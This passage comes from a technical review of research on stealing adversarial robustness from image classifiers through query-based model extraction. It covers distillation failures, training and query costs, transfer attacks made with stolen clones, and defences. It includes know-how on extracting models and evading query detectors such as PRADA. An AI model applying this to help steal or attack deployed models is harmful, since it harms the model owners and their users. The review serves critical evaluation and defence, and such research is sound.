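| IAD, then adversarial training | 61.44% | 65.74% | 29.12% | 25.50% |
| RSLAD, then adversarial training | 60.34% | 65.70% | 30.20% | 23.62% |
| BEST | 71.24% | 71.50% | 29.88% | 29.76% |

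Li and colleagues' claim that BEST achieves both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness holds at the last epoch. At the most robust epoch, three of the five alternatives score higher than BEST under PGD-20, and JBDA with adversarial training leads BEST by 3 points. On CIFAR-100, the same method leads by 1.2 points, while the other four are slightly behind BEST. BEST's clean accuracy at that epoch is about 8 to 12 points higher than the alternatives' across the two datasets.

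The JBDA result calls for some caution because it wasn't tested with AutoAttack, and PGD-20 badly overestimated the VGG clone's robustness. But adversarially trained networks usually lose only a few points under AutoAttack. A loss of 3 or 4 points would put this clone at about 29 or 30%, close to BEST's 29.20%.

The 30.38% in the top row must come mainly from the adversarial training that follows extraction, because extraction with ordinary images alone gives a clone with almost no robustness. The thief can do that training without sending the target any altered images, so a score of about 30% doesn't prove that the clone's robustness was stolen.

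BEST does seem to get a better combination of clean and robust accuracy from the target. It matches the robustness of the two-step methods and classifies many more clean images correctly. It also avoids most of their robust overfitting, though a thief with separate validation images could instead stop the two-step methods' training early.

### Controls that are still missing

The most useful missing experiment is adversarial training on the thief's own 5,000 images with their true labels, starting from the same pre-trained network and using the same random changes to the images. This would measure R₀, the robustness the thief could get without stealing anything. If R₀ were near 30%, BEST's contribution would be higher clean accuracy, not robustness.

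A second version would keep BEST's uncertain examples but label each one with the true class of the original image. Comparing that clone with the normal BEST clone would show how much the target's answers help, because everything else would be the same. It would also show whether the target helps most on images where its answer differs from the true class, since the two clones' labels would differ only on those images.

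The case for inheritance is simpler for DFHL-RS, because its thief starts with no photographs or true labels and so has no training set for building a robust model alone. The target's answers near the clone's boundary clearly matter too, since adversarial training on the target's labels for unaltered synthetic images gave only 11.43% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Yuan and colleagues did not repeat the attack on a non-robust target, so they did not test whether the high-entropy examples would make a clone robust without a robust target.

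One experiment bears on how closely the clone follows its target near the decision boundary. It measured how often adversarial images made on another network fooled the target. With PGD-20 and a budget of 8/255, images made on the DFHL-RS clone succeeded 24.59% of the time, compared with 24.33% for images made on a separate network adversarially trained on the target's own training data. With a budget of 12/255, the separate network did slightly better, at 40.44% against the clone's 39.25%.

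By this measure, the clone is no more similar to the target than an independently trained robust model is. That is impressive for an attacker with no data, but it means we can't use a high transfer rate to tell a copy from an independently trained robust model.

A more direct test would compare which images each model still classifies correctly under attack. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues introduced "joint accuracy", the share of images that target and clone both classify correctly. Measuring joint accuracy on attacked images would show how often the two models are robust on the same images. Some images are easy for every robust network, so researchers would also need to measure the overlap between the target and an independent robust model. If the clone overlaps with the target much more than that model does, the clone has probably inherited something specific from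 the target.

### A protocol for a credible claim

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* contains the most detailed recent advice on evaluating extraction attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote it with accuracy, agreement and transferability in mind, so it says little about stolen robustness. Their recommendations still cover many of the problems above, and a credible claim needs only a few additions:

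1. State in advance what the thief has: the images, the type of answer, the query budget, any knowledge of the target's architecture and any pre-trained network. Only 18 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed say whether the clone was pre-trained, and pre-training was worth 8.5 points of robust accuracy to BEST.
2. Compare the attack with others that give the thief the same knowledge, and run them all against the same target.
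3. Keep the standard test set whole and use it only for the final scores. Choose epochs and settings on separate images, and include any queries used to label them in the budget.
4. Attack both the target and the clone directly with AutoAttack, and publish the scores of its four attacks next to a PGD score. If PGD is far above AutoAttack, or the clone contains an unusual component, design an attack for that clone.
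5. Repeat the theft several times from different random starts, and publish which images each clone withstands so that others can calculate paired errors.
6. Report clean accuracy, agreement and robust accuracy as raw scores before converting anything to gaps or fractions.
7. Run three controls with the same images and starting network: adversarial training on true labels, the same attack on an ordinary target, and theft followed by adversarial training. For a data-free attack, which has no true labels, use the other two.
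8. Release the code and report the controls even when they weaken the claim.

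## Why the most robust target is not always the best to copy

A thief choosing between several robust targets can make a mistake by copying the one with the highest robust accuracy. The best-studied evidence for this comes from adversarial distillation, which is much easier than theft because the student trains on the teacher's own training images and receives soft labels. Some distillation methods also use the teacher's gradients.

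### Strong teachers with weak students

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used six methods to distill 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench into ResNet-18 students. The table shows four of these teachers, each named after the lead author of its paper, and the students distilled from them with RSLAD.

| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's PGD-20 loss after its peak, in points | Adversarial variance | Transferable samples |
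|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson (WideResNet-94-16) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20% |
| Rebuffi (WideResNet-70-16) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68% |
| Gowal (WideResNet-28-10) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15% |
| Chen (WideResNet-34-10) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98% |

A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scores 46.46%, so learning from the most robust network on the leaderboard was worse than having no teacher. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its students' average robust accuracy is −0.33, based on the published figures.

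Zi and colleagues had reported a milder version of this, called robust saturation, in which students improve as the teacher gets somewhat stronger, then get worse again. Teacher size explains little of the variation here, although the usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small student can't reproduce what a very large teacher does. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10s with 36 million parameters each, and their students' average scores range from 41.8% to 48.5%. Two teachers about as small as the student also gave worse results than one about 16 times the student's size.

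### Confident teachers

The teachers with poor students were very confident. Even on images altered to fool the student, their answers had low entropy, with nearly all the probability on one class, while the better teachers spread it more widely. Lee and Chung connect this to robust overfitting, which lowered the scores of the Bartoldson and Gowal students by 5 to 7 points after their peak and barely affected the other two.

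To study the connection, they measured how much a student depends on the particular images it was trained on. They split the training set into two random halves, trained a student on each, and attacked both students on the same test images. If ŷ is one student's prediction under attack and ȳ is the normalised geometric mean of the two predictions, the adversarial variance is the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar y,\hat y)$$

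over students and test images, repeated for two random splits. A high value means that two students with the same teacher respond to attacks quite differently, which suggests that each has learned peculiarities of its own half. The Gowal teacher's value was about 50 times the Chen teacher's. The four teachers also stayed in the same order when Lee and Chung used more splits or more repetitions.

Teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so the most useful experiment changed only the labels. Lee and Chung mixed the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's soft labels in increasing proportions. For example, if the teacher gives cat 60%, dog 30% and ship 10%, an equal mixture with the true label "cat" gives 80%, 15% and 5%. As the share of the true label grew, the student's adversarial variance and robust overfitting both increased.

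However, soft labels help only if their probabilities reflect a robust network's predictions for the image. Zi and colleagues report that neither artificially smoothed labels nor soft labels from a non-robust network improved robustness.

### Attacks that carry over to the teacher

Lee and Chung attribute the failures to a shortage of what they call transferable adversarial samples. Let x_S be an image altered to attack the student, x_T the same image altered to attack the teacher, and T(x) the teacher's soft label for the original. The image counts as transferable if

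$$\mathrm{KL}(T(x_S),T(x))\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(T(x_S),T(x_T)),$$

that is, if the student's attack moves the teacher's answer closer to its answer under a direct attack than to its original one.

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 90% on the original image and 50% under a direct attack, with the rest going to "dog". If an attack made against the student lowers the teacher's "cat" probability to 65%, the teacher's new output has a divergence of 0.23 from its original output and 0.05 from its output under direct attack, so the image is transferable. If the attack lowers "cat" only to 85%, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.27, so the image is not transferable. "Cat" remains the teacher's top class in both cases, so an image can be transferable without causing the teacher to misclassify it. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers correctly classified about 99% of the training images that Lee and Chung had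 altered to attack their students.

The share of transferable samples predicts a student's robustness far better than the teacher's own robustness does. Across the 15 teachers, the correlation between this share and the students' average score is 0.94. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher. With the Gowal teacher fixed, training the student against stronger attacks raised both the share and the student's robust accuracy. A high share may therefore be partly a result of successful distillation rather than a cause of it.

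Another experiment gives only modest support to the causal claim. After 90 epochs on all the images, Lee and Chung continued training one student of the Bartoldson teacher on the 4,839 transferable images and another on the remaining 45,161. These students scored 44.00% and 43.05%, respectively, against 44.42% for a student that kept using the full set. The transferable images, about a tenth of the set, were thus slightly more useful than the rest, but dropping the supposedly harmful images didn't improve on using them all.

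### Giving confident answers less weight

Lee and Chung's remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but gives less weight to those on which the teacher is confident. It multiplies each image's training loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction for the altered image. If a ten-class teacher gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives that class 60% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.55, so the second image gets about 20 times the weight. SAAD uses entropy as a proxy for transferability, which would take longer to compute because it requires attacking the teacher too.

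The best earlier method in these tests was indirect gradient matching (IGDM), which is also designed to align the student's gradients with the teacher's. The figures below are AutoAttack scores averaged over three training runs. The Wang teachers are large WideResNets trained with synthetic images, and the Tiny-ImageNet student is a variant of ResNet-18.

| Dataset and teacher | Student | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
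|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | ResNet-18 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | ResNet-18 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang | ResNet-18 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wang | PreActResNet-18 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

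Part of SAAD's gain comes from averaging the student's parameters over the second half of training, rather than from the reweighting. The other methods in the table don't do this averaging. When Lee and Chung added it to IGDM, its ResNet-18 student of the Gowal teacher rose to 48.18%, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2.

Changing the teacher helps more than improving the method. A ResNet-18 student trained with ordinary IGDM reached 53.45% using the Chen teacher, the least robust of the four in the first table. That is 3 points more than SAAD achieved with the Bartoldson teacher.

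### Images a small network can't learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026), by the same researchers, looks for the underlying cause. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, with ten random starts for each of six training methods, and attacked each network's most robust epoch on the CIFAR-10 training images. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

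Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2 and 5,217 for ResNet-18, but only 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so most are not mislabelled or hopelessly ambiguous. The number of unlearnable images also rose with the perturbation budget, from 38 at 2/255 to 7,865 at 10/255 for ResNet-18.

A large teacher may have learned robust features in these images that the student can't represent. If the teacher is confident about the images, the student has to match that confidence without those features, and according to the theory it does so by memorising noise.

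The mathematical model reduces this to two classes and inputs made of several patches. One patch contains the signal, which is a feature **u** in learnable inputs and a feature **v** in unlearnable ones. The others contain random noise. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay orthogonal to **v**, so **v** has no effect on its output. Both teachers are robust and confident about learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of 50%, while the "bad" one uses **v** to give the correct class a probability close to 100%.

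Let z be the student's score in favour of the correct class and q the teacher's probability for that class. The slope of the training loss with respect to z is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-q,$$

the student's probability for the correct class minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable input the student starts near z = 0, which means a probability of 50%. With the good teacher, q is also 50%, so the slope is zero and there is nothing to correct. With the bad teacher, q is close to 100% and the slope is about −0.5, so training keeps pushing z upwards. The student can't use **v** to raise its score, which leaves only the noise in that particular input.

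### What the proof covers

By the theorem, both students learn the useful feature **u**. The student's robust error on new learnable inputs tends to zero with the good teacher, but with the bad teacher it is at least about one half, no better than guessing, because an attacker can use the memorised noise to override **u**.

The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the number of training inputs squared, and that only a few inputs are unlearnable. It also assumes that the signal is stronger than the attack, and that the attack is larger than the typical noise in each coordinate. The guarantee for the good teacher covers only a limited training time, but that is long enough for the bad teacher's student to memorise noise.

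Two further assumptions limit what the theorem can explain about real networks. First, the theorem assumes that the student is blind to **v** rather than deriving this from the student's small size. Second, the training attacks change only the signal patch, while the attack that defeats the student at test time can change every patch. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* presents the restricted training attack as an idealisation that makes the failure more telling, but training on perturbed noise patches might have made the student rely on them less.

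### Tests on synthetic data and photographs

The first test was a simulation of the model. As the share of unlearnable inputs grew, students of the bad teacher reached 100% robust accuracy in training, but their robust test accuracy collapsed. Students of the good teacher stayed robust. The simulation used 200 inputs of 100 dimensions, far from the regime the proof covers, so the effect doesn't seem to require the proof's extreme conditions.

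They then built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable photographs replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robust overfitting got worse for students of the confident Gowal teacher and for networks trained on true labels without a teacher. For students of the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%.

A test with random labels gives the most direct evidence of memorisation. The researchers shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on those images in training, and its test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did serious damage. Whatever the network learned from the unlearnable images apparently did not depend on their labels being right.

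The perturbation budget provides another check, because a smaller budget leaves fewer unlearnable images:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Student of Chen teacher, robust accuracy | Student of Gowal teacher, robust accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 |
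| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost every image is learnable, as the theory predicts.

The paper also proposes choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on unlearnable images, which a single adversarially trained network can approximately identify. Across 19 RobustBench teachers, this entropy correlated with the student's robust accuracy at above 0.9. Several of these teachers share a training method, including the two from Chen's team, so they are not 19 independent tests.

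### Does this apply to a thief with hard labels?

The closest thing to a direct test in model theft comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used the data-free attack DFHL-RS to copy six CIFAR-10 targets into ResNet-18 clones. The targets differ in architecture and were trained with standard PGD adversarial training, TRADES, or STAT-AWP, a newer method that also perturbs the network's parameters during training.

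| Target | Training | Target, clean | Target, AutoAttack | Clone, clean | Clone, AutoAttack | Robustness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.57% | 47.91% | 77.86% | 39.51% | 82% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.85% | 48.09% | 72.15% | 37.09% | 77% |
| ResNet-18 | STAT-AWP | 83.03% | 52.19% | 72.24% | 37.73% | 72% |
| WideResNet | PGD | 86.48% | 52.14% | 77.75% | 36.55% | 70% |
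| WideResNet | TRADES | 84.38% | 52.21% | 71.04% | 33.94% | 65% |
| WideResNet | STAT-AWP | 86.41% | 56.63% | 73.81% | 38.13% | 67% |

The least robust of the six targets produced the most robust clone. Among the ResNet-18 targets, the one trained with STAT-AWP was 4.3 points more robust than the one trained with PGD, but its clone was 1.8 points less robust than the PGD target's clone.

That reversal is weaker evidence than the 39.51% suggests, because that figure is the best of five results whose average is almost the same as the STAT-AWP clone's score. With WideResNet targets, STAT-AWP gave the most robust clone. It is safer to conclude that a few extra points of robustness in the target added little or nothing to the clone's robustness. The difference in clean accuracy is clearer, since clones of PGD-trained targets were 4 to 7 points more accurate than the others in both halves of the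 table.

Teacher confidence can't explain these results the way it explains distillation, because the thief never sees the target's confidence. A hard label has zero entropy however unsure the target was, so SAAD would give every image a weight of zero. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proves that, in its two-layer model, a confident teacher has almost the same effect on unlearnable inputs as hard labels do. By that reasoning, a thief with hard labels is always in the same position as a student with a bad teacher.

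Li and colleagues' stolen clones only partly fit this. After its peak, their ARD clone lost more than twice as much robust accuracy with hard labels as with soft ones, but their BEST clone, which also used hard labels, lost almost none.

One possible reason, which these experiments don't test, is that BEST and DFHL-RS query the target with the altered image. If the target's boundary runs close to an image, the target will label some altered versions "cat" and others "dog". Over many epochs the clone receives a mixture of labels around that image, which has much the same effect as an uncertain soft label. A more robust target would return "cat" nearly every time, so the clone would be trained to hold that label around an image it may not be able to learn robustly. This could also explain why STAT-AWP's extra robustness didn't reach the ResNet-18 clone. Experimenters would have to check this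 by recording how often each target's label changes around images that the clone can't learn robustly.

A larger clone should have fewer unlearnable images, which may be why Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-18 clone was more robust than their smaller MobileNetV2 clone. But their even larger WideResNet clone was hardly more robust than the ResNet-18, so something else, perhaps the queries or the synthetic images, probably limits the larger clones.

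A thief who receives soft labels is in a better position, because SAAD's weights need only the target's outputs on altered images. The thief could therefore add them to ARD without access to the target's gradients. In Lee and Chung's distillation tests with the Gowal teacher, that combination raised accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack from 42.22% to 50.39%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The thief could also estimate a target's confidence from a small batch of altered images before making the rest of the queries. Lee and Chung used the target's own training images. The target would probably be less confident on the thief's images, so their results may overstate how much a confident target would hamper this thief.

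## What robustness costs to build and to steal

The two teams that set out to steal robustness both justify the attack by the expense of training a robust model. Li and colleagues argue that robust models attract thieves because training them takes more computation and data, and Yuan and colleagues write that this expense makes theft "a more lucrative prospect". Neither team compares the monetary cost of stealing a robust model with that of training one, but at the scale of their experiments, stealing costs far more.

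### The cost of a training step

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure training compute in forward passes. A forward pass runs an image through the network once. Working back through the network to find how each parameter affects the loss takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes about three.

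Their adversarial step uses a ten-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss, and it takes 27:

- 1 pass gives the model's output on the clean image.
- 20 passes go on the attack. Each PGD step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which is cheaper than usual because it computes gradients for the image and not for the parameters.
- 2 passes compute the loss on the clean and the altered image.
- 4 passes take the gradient of that loss back through the network for both images.

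An adversarial step therefore takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. By the same count, the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 passes (14 for the attack and 3 for the update), or 5.7 times the ordinary amount.

### What the leading model cost

The owner of a robust model also needs more images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 500 million images, counting repeats, the equivalent of 10,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Most of the images came from three generative models, which produced 100 million each. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and generating the images took further computation.

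At a rough estimate, 10²¹ operations of adversarial training would cost nearly $40,000 on a rented V100, an older data-centre GPU. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training takes about 7,822 operations per parameter per image, which comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations for 5,000 images on a WideResNet-28-10 with its 36 million parameters. Li and colleagues' V100 processed that many images in 80 seconds. At the same speed, 10²¹ operations would take about 16,000 hours, and Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists a V100 at $2.48 an hour. Newer GPUs need far fewer hours. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimates imply about 660 hours for an H100 at full speed, though real training runs slower.

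The final run also accounts for only part of the computation. The whole study involved 238 training runs and more than 10²² operations, at least some of which were used to find a good combination of network size and data. The search led to a network with 79 million parameters that scored 71.59% under AutoAttack. The previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%.

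Further gains seem to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness from network size and training data, and in these laws robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s. The limit is partly due to the test itself, because some altered images no longer match their labels, which more training cannot fix. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that the record network got wrong, and on that evidence the team judged that 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class.

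Later work has not made top-level robustness easy to achieve. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255, none of them published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. The most promising shortcut was *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added operations to an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The apparent gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under the stronger attack described earlier.

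### Cheaper ways to train

Few model owners need record robustness. Two methods, "free" and "fast" adversarial training, reduce the computation spent on the attack inside each training step. The free version uses the same backward pass to alter the images and update the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the alterations build up. The fast version alters the images with a single gradient step from a random starting point.

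Bartoldson and colleagues count five passes for a fast adversarial training step, two for the attack and three for the update. That is less than twice the compute of an ordinary training step and about a fifth of the compute of standard adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

Training against one-step images can fail badly, as Mądry and colleagues found, but the random start helps a good deal. The weakest of the ten RobustBench models in *Auto-ART* (2026) is a fast-trained network from 2020, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%. That is less than a percentage point below the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, and higher than that of any clone that Li and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues stole.

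### The thief's query bill

BEST's most robust clones needed about 100 passes through the thief's 5,000 images, or 500,000 queries. When Li and colleagues shortened the schedule to 400,000 queries, clean accuracy fell from 71.24% to 68.50%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 29.20% to 26.40%.

DFHL-RS starts with no photographs and sends 38.4 million queries. Much of this comes from working without data, since data-free attacks that copy only accuracy also need many queries. Yuan and colleagues put DFME and Dual Students at 20 million queries each and MAZE at 30 million.

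Nobody sells access to a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, but the prices of general image-recognition services give an idea of what these queries would cost. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing*, recognising the objects in an image costs 0.1 cents for each of the first million images in a month, 0.08 cents for the next 4 million, 0.06 cents for the next 30 million and 0.025 cents after that. If the thief sent all of DFHL-RS's queries in one month, the bill would be

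$$\$1{,}000+\$3{,}200+\$18{,}000+\$850=\$23{,}050.$$

The same job costs 0.15 cents per image under Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, and 0.1 cents after 5 million images. An example from Oracle uses a price of 0.025 cents per image.

Free allowances are small compared with what these attacks need, although Li and colleagues say that queries will add no cost in practice because many services offer free ones. AWS's traditional allowance for new customers is 1,000 images a month, or 0.2% of what BEST needs. Customers who have joined since July 2025 can instead get up to $200 in credits, which would cover two fifths of BEST's bill and less than 1% of DFHL-RS's.

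### Theft compared with training

Li and colleagues report that one pass of adversarial training over 5,000 images takes a ResNet-18 17 seconds on a V100. At that speed, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 170 seconds, and 200 passes would take 9.4 hours. Renting the GPU from Google Cloud for that long would cost $23.

The table compares this with the two attacks. The attacks' GPU times are based on Li and colleagues' figure of 19 seconds per 5,000 queries, which includes making the query images, querying the target and training the clone. DFHL-RS makes its queries with a similar ten-step search, so its speed should be roughly the same, excluding the short time it spends generating images.

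| | BEST | DFHL-RS, half the queries | DFHL-RS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 500,000 | 19.2 million | 38.4 million | None |
| Query bill, AWS | $500 | $12,720 | $23,050 | – |
| Query bill, Google Cloud | $749 | $21,699 | $40,899 | – |
| Query bill, Oracle | $125 | $4,800 | $9,600 | – |
| V100 time | 0.5 hours | 20 hours | 41 hours | 9.4 hours |
| GPU rental | $1 | $50 | $101 | $23 |
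| Clean accuracy | 71.24% | 73.81–75.79% | 77.86% | 82.92% |
| AutoAttack | 29.20% | 34.73–36.42% | 39.51% | 47.90% |

At AWS's prices, BEST's queries cost over 20 times as much as training a robust ResNet-18, and DFHL-RS's cost about 1,000 times as much. Even at Oracle's rate, the lowest of the three, BEST's queries cost five times as much as training. Both clones are also less accurate and less robust than the network that $23 of training would produce.

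The half-budget column gives a range because the result depends on how Yuan and colleagues halved the queries. They summarise the loss as about 2 points of clean accuracy and 3 of robust accuracy, but those figures match only the case with the smallest loss. At AWS's prices, the second 19.2 million queries cost $10,330 and raise robust accuracy by 3.1 to 4.8 points, which works out to more than $2,000 per point.

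DFHL-RS doesn't save computation either. It trains the clone on 38.4 million altered images, while 200 passes through CIFAR-10 come to 10 million. BEST uses much less GPU time than full adversarial training, but only because the thief has a tenth of the images and makes half as many passes.

Li and colleagues conclude that theft becomes more efficient as the target grows, but they compare training a large network with stealing it into a small one. Per 5,000 images, adversarial training of a WideResNet-28-10 takes 80 seconds, and stealing it with a ResNet-18 clone takes 19. Training a ResNet-18 directly takes 17, so the saving comes from the smaller network. Full training of the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 would take about 44 hours and cost $110, which is still less than BEST would cost at AWS's prices.

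### When theft is the cheaper option

What matters to a thief is the cheapest other way to get an equally good model, which may have little to do with what the owner spent. Suppose that building one takes n images, that collecting and labelling each image costs c, and that training costs T. Let P be the query bill and S the cost of training the clone. Theft is cheaper when

$$P+S<nc+T.$$

Take a thief who has no images and would otherwise have to assemble a training set the size of CIFAR-10. With AWS's prices, DFHL-RS costs $23,151 in total, so

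$$c>\frac{\$23{,}151-\$23}{50{,}000}\approx\$0.46.$$

Stealing a robust model is cheaper than building one if images cost more than 46 cents each to collect and label. This comparison is biased towards theft, because the clone has 39.51% robust accuracy while the model it is compared with has about 48%. Building a model only as robust as the clone might take a smaller training set.

The threshold is lower for BEST because the thief already has 5,000 images and lacks only their labels. If the queries cost $500, the same money would pay for hand labels at 10 cents each. Nobody has run the control experiment that would show whether a network trained on those labels is as robust as the BEST clone.

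Almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat or a ship, but labeling a medical scan may need a specialist, whose time costs far more than 10 or 46 cents per image. Some images are hard to get at any price. Scarce data is therefore the most convincing reason to steal a robust model, and Yuan and colleagues designed their attack with this in mind. But they tested the attack only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it is unknown how well it would copy a robust classifier of faces or scans.

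Stealing a large network could also be worthwhile if its extra robustness carries over to the clone. The owner's training cost rises with the size of the network and its training set, while the thief's query bill depends on how many images the thief sends. By the V100 estimate, Bartoldson and colleagues' network cost more to train than DFHL-RS's queries would cost on AWS. But distilling that same network into a ResNet-18 gave poor results, so there is little reason to expect the extra robustness to carry over. The thief could use a larger clone, but it would cost more to train.

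Data-free attacks are also harder to run against targets that classify large photographs. Li and colleagues point out that training an image generator is easy at CIFAR-10's resolution but takes considerable computation for ImageNet. So theft might save the most money on the targets where data-free attacks are hardest to run.

None of these reasons applies to CIFAR-10 itself. Its images and labels are public, training is inexpensive, and many robust models on RobustBench are free to download.

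### Attacking the target through its clone

A thief may want a clone mainly to make adversarial images that fool the target. Copying the target's robustness can then be more useful than the clone's accuracy suggests, because images that fool an ordinary network seldom fool a robust one. Djilani and colleagues found on ImageNet that the success of such transferred attacks depends heavily on how closely the robustness of the attacker's network matches the target's.

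Yuan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this. They used PGD-20 to generate adversarial images on several networks, then tested their adversarially trained ResNet-18 on those images. DFME and the hard-label attack of Sanyal and colleagues were designed to copy only a model's accuracy.

| Network used to make the images | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
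| DFME clone | 3.71% | 9.06% | 15.80% |
| Sanyal and colleagues' clone | 6.11% | 14.52% | 23.93% |
| DFHL-RS clone | 10.54% | 24.59% | 39.25% |
| Separate network, adversarially trained on the target's data | 10.27% | 24.33% | 40.44% |
| The target itself (full access) | 13.54% | 31.25% | 49.02% |

At a budget of 8/255, the DFHL-RS clone is almost three times as effective as the DFME clone. At all three budgets, it achieves between 78% and 80% of the success rate of an attacker with full access. Yuan and colleagues say that its disadvantage against such an attacker shrinks as the budget gets smaller, which is true in percentage points, though the ratio stays nearly constant.

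These success rates seem to be shares of all test images, including those the target misclassifies without an attack. With full access to the target, PGD-20 lowers its accuracy from 82.57% to 51.31%, a drop of 31.26 points, which nearly matches the reported success rate of 31.25%. If the rates are shares of all test images, attack images made on the DFHL-RS clone reduce the target's accuracy to about 58%, which means they succeed on about 30% of the images the target originally classified correctly.

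The separately trained network did as well as the stolen one without querying the target, and training it would cost about $23 at the V100 rate. An attacker who has suitable training data therefore doesn't need to steal the target to attack it. Without such data, the attacker faces the same calculation as before, except that the value of the theft now depends on what a successful attack is worth.

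An attacker interested in only a few images may not need a clone. Square Attack works directly on the target if the service returns scores, and AutoAttack's version uses at most 5,000 queries per image, or $5 at AWS's starting price. DFHL-RS's query budget would be enough to attack 7,680 images this way. A clone is the better choice when the attacker wants to alter many more images than that, and it works even if the service returns only hard labels.

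### Defences against robustness theft

Model owners can try to make answers less useful to a thief, detect the thief, or raise the cost of querying. Li and colleagues considered all three defenses against BEST.

Some defences slightly change the scores a service returns without changing the top class. They have no effect on BEST or DFHL-RS, which use only the top class.

Detectors look for unusual queries so that the service can return wrong answers. PRADA assumes that the differences between ordinary customers' images follow a bell curve and that the differences between a thief's artificial images don't. It detected none of the queries from the standard version of BEST, which produced the results in the table above. When BEST ran without random changes to the images, PRADA learned to recognise every uncertain example after 6,180 queries, about 1% of BEST's budget. Another detector, SEAT,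 bans accounts that repeatedly send similar images. Li and colleagues expect that a thief could get round it, but they report no experiment.

Proof of work looked like the most promising defence. The customer's computer must solve a puzzle before the service answers, and the puzzles get harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. BEST's queries reveal a lot because they lie near the decision boundary. Li and colleagues found that the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of queries, and they call this a strong defence against their attack. It can also make ordinary customers wait longer. If the difficulty of each puzzle instead depends only on the current query, and not on what the customer has already learned, the thief's total computation grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

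Li and colleagues tested how many queries a detector catches and how much those queries cost. Their tests don't show how robust a clone would be if the thief trained it on the wrong answers that a detector triggers, and the clone's clean accuracy would not be enough to establish this. To show that a defence protects robustness, its designers would have to steal the defended model and run AutoAttack on the clone.

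Ordinary commercial terms also provide some protection. Sending DFHL-RS's 38.4 million queries in 30 days requires about 15 per second, which a limit on each customer's traffic could prevent. AWS's volume discounts reduce the price of those queries to $23,050, from $38,400 at a flat 0.1 cents per image.
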